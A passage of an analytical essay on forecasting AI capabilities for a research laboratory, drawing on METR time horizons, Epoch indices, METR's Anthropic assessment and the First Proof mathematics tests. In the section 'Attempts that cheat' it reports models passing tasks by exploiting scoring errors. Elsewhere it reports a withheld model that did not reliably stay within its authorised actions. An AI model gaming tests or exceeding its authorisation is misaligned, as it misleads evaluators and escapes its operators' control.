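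*tdko's Shortform* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% on METR's original suite. The two horizons are 2.45 doublings apart, and the log-odds of 80% are 1.39, so $\beta$, the drop in log-odds per doubling of task length, is about 0.57. The logistic curve then gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 90% chance of completing a task of about nine minutes.

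The line in step 5 turns a horizon $h_0$ on date $d_0$ into a forecast for date $d$, where $T$ is the doubling time:

$$h(d) = h_0 \cdot 2^{(d - d_0)/T}$$

Steps 1 to 4 don't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than a product of the method. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic trends on models released up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse. It rejected a curve that levels off because growth had shown no sign of slowing. Without a slowdown in the data, a small change in the measurements can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

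### Three trends from the same table

When it introduced the 1.1 suite in January, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods. The longest horizon in its table was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. The end of 2026 is 402 days after that. With a doubling time of 130.8 days, this makes 3.07 doublings, and $320 \times 2^{3.07}$ minutes is about 45 hours. The other two periods give very different forecasts:

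| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Horizon on 31 December 2026 | Horizon on 30 June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 22 hours | 150 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 45 hours | 800 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 124 hours | 8,900 hours |

The choice of period alone changes the forecast for the end of 2026 more than fivefold. For June 2028, the date in the tumour laboratory's forecasts, the difference is almost sixtyfold, from about a month of full-time work to more than four years.

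The starting value is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes. Extrapolating from those two values with the middle doubling time gives 24 and 102 hours at the end of 2026.

A trend line fitted to a long period covers more models, so one unusual release affects it less. A short period is a better guide if developers have changed how they train models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, puts recent growth in task length at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success. Developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. The post argues that growth will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once it makes up a sizable part.

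The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's January update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend line steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The update also moved to different test software, but METR found that this explained only a small share of the change.

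### A forecast that looked too low within weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast of the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. In March, she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the trend since 2019 had implied slightly less than 20 hours. She had raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up.

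Cotra made the forecast two weeks before METR published the new table. On the original suite, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, and the three trends would have given 20, 26 and 62 hours. Her median was therefore close to the two slower trends, and her 80th percentile was well below the fastest one. A wider interval would have covered the possibility that the fastest trend would continue. The new suite then doubled that trend's forecast from 62 to 124 hours, before anyone had measured a new model.

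Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. This was already half of Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year, with more than ten months to go. By early March she no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at year's end. She guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by then, if it was still measurable.

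The estimate of 12 hours is weak evidence on its own. Its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower bound equals the January estimate for Opus 4.5, so the interval is consistent with anything from no progress to a twelvefold increase in under three months. Cotra also considered the suite's 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. She pointed to AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Those projects had unusually precise specifications, so they provide little evidence about vaguer work of the same length.

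### Success rates above 50%

A research group can rarely use a method that fails half the time. If the tumour laboratory wants acceptable analyses for 18 of 20 datasets, it needs a success rate of 90%. With GPT-5's value of $\beta$, the 90% horizon is about one fifteenth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would reach 90% success only on tasks of up to about 2.7 hours.

At 131 days per doubling, this 15-fold gap means that the 90% horizon would reach a given length about 17 months (3.9 doublings) after the 50% horizon did. The calculation assumes that $\beta$ stays the same and that horizons at every success rate grow equally fast. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result.

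Running a model again helps less than it would if attempts were independent, because repeated attempts at the same task often have the same outcome. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed tasks half the time, one attempt per task would solve 50% of all the tasks on average. A second attempt would raise this to only 58%, rather than the 75% expected if all attempts were independent. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models, with 83% of the sets of repeated runs being all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent.

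### Few long tasks and estimated human times

METR's 1.1 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, twice as many as the original. METR measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Paying several experts to spend days on one task is expensive, and many may not finish. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the human times across the whole suite are expert values.

The effect on a forecast depends on the kind of error. If METR overestimated every human time by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time wouldn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times, applied to all tasks, changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3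 in either direction. At 131 days per doubling, that shifts the date when models reach any given horizon by about five months.

ErnestScribbler's analysis, a forum post with code written mostly by AI, does not test for one possible error. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easier tasks, which could change the doubling time itself.

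Nguyen and Fithian question whether doubling the time a task takes people always adds the same amount of difficulty, and in METR's data it doesn't. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for models, so raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Curves that allow for this flat stretch predicted held-out results better than METR's approach, mainly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Today's models are far past that range, but there may be other flat or steep stretches among longer tasks, which the suite has too few of to show them. A trend line would predict too short a horizon for models that reach a flat stretch and too long a horizon for those that reach a steep one.

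By early 2026 the suite had few tasks left that the best models couldn't solve, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes it as nearly saturated. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. A forecaster can't tell from such a result whether growth has sped up or slowed.

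### Attempts that cheat

Models sometimes earn a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting an error in the scoring program. METR uses AI models and keywords to search for such attempts, and several people then review the suspicious ones and decide how to score them.

The scoring rule can change the horizon by more than a year's progress on the slowest trend. Imagine a model that honestly solves 30% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, cheats on another 30% and fails the rest. With GPT-5's value of $\beta$, the horizon depends on what the evaluator does with the cheating:

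| Treatment of cheating | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 30% | about 6 hours |
| Leave it out | 43% | about 11 hours |
| Count it as success | 60% | about 26 hours |

Counting cheating as failure suits a laboratory that wants to know what work it would get from the model today. It may underestimate ability, though, because a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly if no shortcut had been available.

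### New tasks in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR replaced its older measurements with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update covers public models and their relevance to AI research. Two weeks earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns one company's internal work.

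Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

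This result can be used to check the January trends, which give 14, 24 and 49 hours for 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. If a working week means 40 hours at a 50% success rate, the result lies between the two faster trends, closer to the fastest, and the horizon reached Cotra's 80th percentile almost four months before her deadline. The check is rough because the figures are second-hand and METR changed the tasks between the two measurements. Still, 40 hours is almost three times the 14 hours given by the trend since 2019, a larger gap than the error in human times that ErnestScribbler considered.

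Results differed on the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America doesn't convert these results into hours, and researchers can't calculate a doubling time from a task that every model fails.

### When a long task is many short ones

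METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent parts. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Screening several hundred papers might take the tumour laboratory's analyst a week, but each paper takes only a few minutes. A model with a horizon far below 40 hours could do the job if its success rate on each paper was high enough.

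Cotra argues that most very long projects can be partly divided into shorter tasks. A programmer can't usefully share an hour of debugging with five colleagues, but a team can divide a month of work and nearly always divides a year of it. If AI agents could split any project into 80-hour pieces, they could make progress on projects of any size, and a horizon of 8,900 hours would give them little advantage over one of 800. Cotra expects this to work for some software but to fall short in general, because people who share a project also rely on an understanding of the whole that they never write down. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

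One of her colleagues has therefore proposed measuring tasks by how long a large team would need, as she recounts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. A team and one person working alone needed about the same time for the tasks in METR's suite up to early 2026, but a team finishes longer projects much sooner. If team time is the better measure of difficulty, horizons measured in solo time should start growing faster than exponentially, and all three January trends would be too low.

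### What a software horizon implies for science

METR's tasks suit its method because they come with complete instructions and a program can score the result. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR rated the messiness of its original tasks on a scale from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, higher than any task METR rated. METR also found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

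Of the laboratory's tasks, writing code to filter bad samples is the most similar to the tasks in METR's suite. Someone can state in advance what the code must do and test it on files with known faults. A statistician has to judge the choice of statistical model, and the value of a proposed experiment may become clear only after months of lab work. Reinforcement learning has helped most where a computer can check the answer, as Newsroom America notes, and it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Forecasters therefore have little reason to assume that the length of tasks models can complete doubles at the same pace for all three kinds of work.

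The suite contains no physical tasks. A model with a 40-hour horizon might write a week's worth of analysis code, but the horizon doesn't measure its ability to grow cells or notice that a sample looks wrong. The length of an experiment is also a poor guide to its difficulty, because a culture that needs five days in an incubator may need only an hour of a technician's time.

Theoretical work is in some ways closer to METR's tasks. A proof of a stated theorem has a definite standard of success, and a researcher may have to hold the whole problem in mind for months. Cotra suggests that a mathematician's year of work on a hard conjecture may be an example of a task that really is a year long. But we can't infer from a model's time horizon on software tasks how long a proof it could find. Choosing a conjecture worth proving is also closer to the judgement tasks that models failed in November.

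METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A laboratory therefore can't use a fixed factor to convert a horizon from one field to another, and in some fields the measure may not work at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's test on video understanding, where the time a task takes people was only weakly related to whether models succeeded, and a similar finding by Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If models fail on five-minute tasks about as often as on five-hour ones, "the longest task a model can do" has no useful meaning in that field.

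Even for programming, horizons overstate how much of the analyst's work a model can do, because METR times people who are new to the task, like a contractor on the first day. Such a person might need 40 hours for an analysis that the laboratory's own analyst, who knows the clinics and their coding habits, finishes in 8. A 40-hour horizon would then correspond to one day of the analyst's work, and only if someone wrote down everything the analyst knows. Horizons on the real research tasks of AI companies are far shorter than METR's, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

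## Why trends break between one model and the next

A trend line rises steadily, but the best available score stays flat until a developer releases a better model, and then jumps. Five years contain enough jumps for a line to fit them well, but the outcome of a six-month forecast may depend on a single release.

### One release early or late

Take an invented index on which a new record model appears every six months and adds 6 points. After $t$ months, the best score is

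$$S(t) = S_0 + 6\left\lfloor \frac{t}{6} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The trend is 12 points a year, so a forecaster should expect a gain of 6 points in six months. But if the next model comes out a week late, the gain is zero. If a rival releases an equally large improvement in the same period, the gain is 12.

| Forecast period | Gain on trend | One release too late | One extra release | Error as a share of the gain |
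|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 0 | 12 | 100% |
| 2 years | 24 | 18 | 30 | 25% |
| 5 years | 60 | 54 | 66 | 10% |

The error is 6 points in every row, but over five years the expected gain is ten times as large.

A change in the rate at which the index rises causes larger errors in longer forecasts. If the index began to rise by 24 points a year, a forecast that assumed 12 would be 6 points too low after six months and 60 points too low after five years. Research groups plan three to 24 months ahead, and over that period either a late release or a change of rate can make a forecast badly wrong.

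A one-off jump is also hard to tell from a lasting change in the rate of improvement. If a model adds 12 points instead of 6, the old trend may resume from the higher level, or scores may keep rising twice as fast. The two possibilities differ by 12 points a year later, and the forecaster has one new data point to choose between them.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared to break the trend in spring 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether Anthropic had used more training compute than the trend implied, since leaked information placed the model in a new tier above the company's Opus models. If so, later models might improve more slowly, though perhaps still faster than before Mythos. The jump might also be smaller than it looked if Anthropic had optimised heavily for its internal benchmarks.

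The record, meaning the highest score by any developer's model, can start rising faster even if no developer speeds up. If developer A's best model scores 100 and gains 8 points a year, while developer B's scores 90 and gains 16, B takes the lead after 15 months and the record then rises twice as fast. Revenue shows a similar effect. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the growth of leading AI companies' combined revenue at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

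### The shift to reasoning models

In late 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on the ECI rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, so the earlier rate must have been about 8 points a year. A forecast that extended the earlier rate from April 2024 would have been about 14 points too low two years later, nearly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

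April 2024 is several months before the first reasoning models came out, but a change can't be dated precisely from a handful of releases.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines the shape of the break more closely, using four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a machine-learning test. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, to the early data for each measure and compared their predictions with later results. It then added one more observation and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction error within six months.

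On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and models without reasoning gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then rose roughly two to three times as fast. More frequent releases can look like faster progress in such a test, so Epoch repeated it on data interpolated between record models and reached the same conclusion.

The exact rate is less certain, because several other accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures. Epoch also can't isolate reasoning as the cause, because over the same few months developers let models use more compute while answering and relied more on reinforcement learning. The choice of the pair of lines that did best also relies partly on hindsight. Epoch's test on the ECI starts in June 2024, when forecasters had no reasoning models to which they could fit the steeper line.

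WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a break. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming, so the faster trend may not hold for work such as experiment design.

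The public ECI then continued to rise at its new rate of about 15 points a year, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

### AI models that speed up AI research

Progress inside Anthropic appears to have sped up a second time. METR had access to the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 people, and published its assessment on 5 November. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, called AECI, which includes models it hasn't released. METR estimated that AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

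METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising faster around the start of that period, so the baseline already includes most of the gain from reasoning models, and the doubling is in addition to that gain.

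METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the scores, and it falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR considered two explanations for the lower figure (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

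For the tumour laboratory, the choice of estimate makes a large difference. From the end of October 2026 to its deadline of 30 June 2028 is 20 months. If each rate held throughout, Anthropic would make this much progress:

| Assumption | Rate compared with March 2024–October 2025 | Progress by June 2028, in months at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate returns | 1.0 | 20 |
| METR's lowest alternative | 1.1 | 22 |
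| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 28 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 38 |
| METR's highest alternative | 2.9 | 58 |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't explain why it lasted. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October, while other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Researchers mostly used models as assistants. METR's reasons are hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

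In informal polls on Slack, staff said the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and a speedup for one person doesn't mean the company speeds up by the same amount.

A large figure is less absurd than it sounds, though. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why AI must speed up researchers far more than twofold to double the overall pace. She took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment. Her argument treats progress as the product of two things, training compute and better algorithms. Their growth rates, $g_c$ and $g_s$, therefore add up. If the total doubles while $g_c$ stays the same, algorithms must improve faster by a factor of

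$$\frac{2(g_s + g_c) - g_c}{g_s} = 2 + \frac{g_c}{g_s}$$

This gives 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as algorithms, and 3 if the two contributed equally. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it.

Better algorithms require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so a pace two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. The match with the Slack polls is suggestive, but the calculation assumes METR's doubling and so can't confirm it.

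METR gave reasons why the estimated acceleration could be too high or too low. The true acceleration could be smaller because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. The benchmarks behind the index are also increasingly saturated. The true acceleration could instead be larger, because AECI has sometimes understated improvements in real use and some growth rates rose further in the most recent data.

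Anthropic's published figures were somewhat lower. In August, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). According to the newsletter thezvi, September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on the model's testing, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 raised the estimate to about 1.7. METR reached 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae. All of these figures fall within METR's interval, so they are not evidence that progress sped up further between September and November.

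### Models that outsiders cannot see

METR's chart included three internal models that, according to Rodriguez, were better than anything available to the public. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The July model had therefore gone unreleased for at least three months when METR published.

An outsider who sees only public models can misjudge the trend. Anthropic's internal models continue the steeper line, which makes it hard to defend the view that Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. But thezvi argues that one could make a case for that view from Anthropic's public models alone.

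A constant delay between training and release would do little harm. If a public model always reached each level six months after an internal one, the public trend would have the right slope and sit six months to the right. The slope goes wrong when the delay changes. Let $I(t)$ be the best internal score and $\ell(t)$ the delay. The best public score is then

$$P(t) = I\big(t - \ell(t)\big)$$

Suppose the delay between internal progress and public release grows from three months to nine over a year. The public score then moves from the internal level three months before the year began to the level three months after it began, so outsiders see only six months of internal progress in twelve months. If the pace of internal progress has doubled, the public trend doesn't change at all. When the developer later shortens the delay, the hidden progress becomes public all at once, and outsiders see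 a jump they could not have predicted from public data.

This example is hypothetical, and nobody outside the companies knows how their delays have changed. But it shows that steady growth in the public ECI is compatible with METR's finding.

### Capable models that laboratories cannot use

Laboratories can't use a model until it is released, and in 2026 developers restricted or withheld several capable ones. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In the safety tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. A forecaster who had predicted its abilities correctly would still have been wrong about what customers could use that month.

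Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro but kept updating its Flash models, according to *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (United Daily News, 2026). It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but restricted access at first. A group that had budgeted for 3.5 Pro would have had to switch to a different line of models or wait without knowing how long.

Developers can also withhold some of a model's capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but limited its most powerful cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Researchers who look for security flaws in hospital software may therefore find that Astra refuses tasks on which it set records, while the limit makes little difference to those who analyse tumours.

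It helps to forecast ability and access separately and then multiply:

$$P(\text{usable}) = P(\text{capable}) \times P(\text{accessible} \mid \text{capable})$$

The laboratory's 40% forecast for June 2028 could combine a 57% chance that an adequate model exists with a 70% chance that, if so, the hospital can use it. If longer safety tests reduced the second probability to 50%, the forecast would fall to about 29%, even though AI had become no less capable. Keeping the probabilities separate also helps the laboratory see which one to revise after news of a delay, since a safety pause reveals little about how well existing models analyse data.

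### Forecasts after November

METR's assessment surprised professional forecasters of AI progress. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was helping the company's staff as much as working four times faster would. Belief in a speedup that large would have moved the post's forecasts much earlier. By November, Cotra thought the speedup might be about tenfold.

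The AI Futures Project, known for its AI 2027 scenario, missed even more clearly. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, its own contribution was a speed-up of $1 + 0.8 \times 0.9$, or about 1.7 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from METR's report. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the project's model.

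They then revised their forecasts for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team without AI. Before the update, the most optimistic of them about the pace of AI had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all of them expected it during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development much. Their methods gave these dates:

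| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in choosing what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend what staff report about AI's help | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the old model that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

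The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it seems, because they draw on overlapping evidence from one company. The February date comes from the few runs of a model that had just failed, and most of those runs assume that AI research judgement is already unusually good in September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. They call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary.

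There is a reasonable case that progress will slow again. *METR Time Horizons* projected that growth would slow by 2027 because there is limited room for more reinforcement learning. Cotra's argument gives another reason, which is that ideas get harder to find, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the doubled pace. If its help stopped growing while the workforce and compute grew as before, progress would drift back towards the old rate. By the same argument, progress could compound if each new model helped enough to more than offset the growing difficulty.

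METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He also said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work, as Scripps News reports.

Developers could also slow down on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September, and The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the supporters. METR finished its work only weeks later, which was too soon to show whether the call had any effect.

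If METR's main estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress in the 12 months to October 2026 as the earlier trend predicted for 23 months. Even if growth then returned to the old rate, Anthropic would stay 11 months ahead of the old forecast.

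## From test scores to results in research

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled applies to well-specified tasks, but much of research isn't well specified. Models do worse as tests become more like research. The drop is easiest to see in mathematics, where some tests are closer to research than others. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems have known answers. It solved seven of ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, and two of 68 that nobody had solved.

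The problems also get harder as they get closer to research, so the drop partly reflects difficulty. Still, a group that saw only the first figure would expect far too much.

### From exam questions to whole projects

Questions with known answers, such as the science questions in GPQA, are the furthest from research because someone has already worded each one to have a single right answer. In a real study, formulating such a question is often a large part of the work.

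Other tests require a piece of work that an evaluator can check. One is GeneBench Pro, the biology test on which OpenAI reported a score of 31.5%. It resembles the tumour laboratory's work more than an exam does, although the evaluator still chooses the question and the data. Even realistic tasks may be a poor guide to when AI will take over real work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the approach of predicting this from complex benchmarks fundamentally flawed. Its example is GDPval, a set of job tasks that hundreds of experts helped to make realistic.

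Tests that use open problems are even closer to real research, because solving an open problem is research. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) collects 82 of them from mathematics and theoretical physics and gives credit for partial progress. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) samples conjectures at random, so that nobody can pick only the ones on which AI happened to succeed. Biology and chemistry are harder to test in this way, because a computer can't confirm a hypothesis about a tumour the way it can check a proof.

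The tests closest to real research give a model a whole project and have experts judge the result. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported two cases in which AI agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Still, the same work would have scored much higher on a benchmark that measured only the engineering.

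### First Proof

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI on problems from their colleagues' unpublished research. For the first batch, in February 2026, they posted ten problems and let anyone try them for a week. The organisers' own trials included GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up. OpenAI thought at least six proofs from its unreleased models were probably right, though mathematicians soon found possible holes in one. Moskowitz writes in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some solutions from this first round were nearly impossible to check, and that it was hard to tell how much people had guided the models.

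Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a stricter test:

1. Mathematicians submitted problems for which they had a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online.
2. They tried the problems on several leading models with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems in the final set.
3. The organisers ran four public systems themselves, with one attempt per problem, a 24-hour limit and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were harnesses built by university teams.
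4. Thirty referees graded the 39 resulting solutions without knowing which system had produced them. Each solution had two or three referees.

On seven of the ten problems, at least one system earned a passing grade, meaning its proof needed at most minor revisions. The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that mainly uses GPT-5.5 Pro, along with Claude and Gemini. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits it with six or seven problems and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with four or five. The counts are ranges because some solutions were borderline.

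These numbers don't measure the share of all research problems a model could solve. The trial in step 2 made the set harder because it was meant to exclude problems with a standard solution. Requiring a short, known proof for each problem made the set easier than open research.

How long a problem had taken people was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Larry Guth spent about a third of his working time over two weeks on Problem 4, or three to four full days, and no system made substantial progress on it. Problem 5 took a group of specialists four to five weeks, yet one system solved it by a new route that impressed the referees. A forecaster who relied on the time horizon would have expected Problem 4 to be easier for the systems than Problem 5.

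Similarity to published work mattered more. Three systems solved Problem 2 by translating a published proof of a related result by Richard Schwartz, who had also set the problem. Schwartz thought that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Some of the solutions copied his terminology and even his labels without crediting him. A model's chances on a research problem may therefore depend on whether someone has already published a solution to a similar one.

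The organisers tested a third batch in October. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June, at a lower cost:

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest proof allowed | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Public models without an academic harness | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 7 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Cost of that run | not given | $117 | $36 |
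| ProofCouncil | not tested | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Cost of that run | not tested | $3,186 | $1,888 |

The rise from five to seven is weak evidence of improvement on its own. A model that solves 60% of such problems on average would often score five on one set of ten and seven on the next. The grading rules also changed in October to deduct points for wrong answers. The fall in cost and the rise since February are clearer.

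The other October entries varied widely. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists four correct solutions for MerLean, a harness that also uses GPT-6 Astra. That is three fewer than Astra solved without MerLean, so a more elaborate harness doesn't always help. Anthropic's entry, Siege, solved three and declined to answer five.

Humanize, the only entry built on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), used Kimi K3 and solved none. Epoch had estimated in May that open-weight models were about four months behind the leaders on general benchmarks. The referees judged the October entry generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which suggests a lag of at least ten months. One entry isn't enough to establish the size of the gap, but the gap matters to the tumour laboratory. If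 the hospital allows only models on its own computers to process patient data, a forecast based on the best commercial model will be too optimistic, and general benchmarks may understate the difference.

A correct proof may also need more work before publication. The referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that announcements of solved problems usually leave out the failures, the cost and the human help. Their benchmark fixes the problems, the budget and the amount of human help in advance. Bloom, who runs a website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures, each of which would have merited a paper in a high-level journal if a person had solved it. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300, 72 hours and no human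 help.

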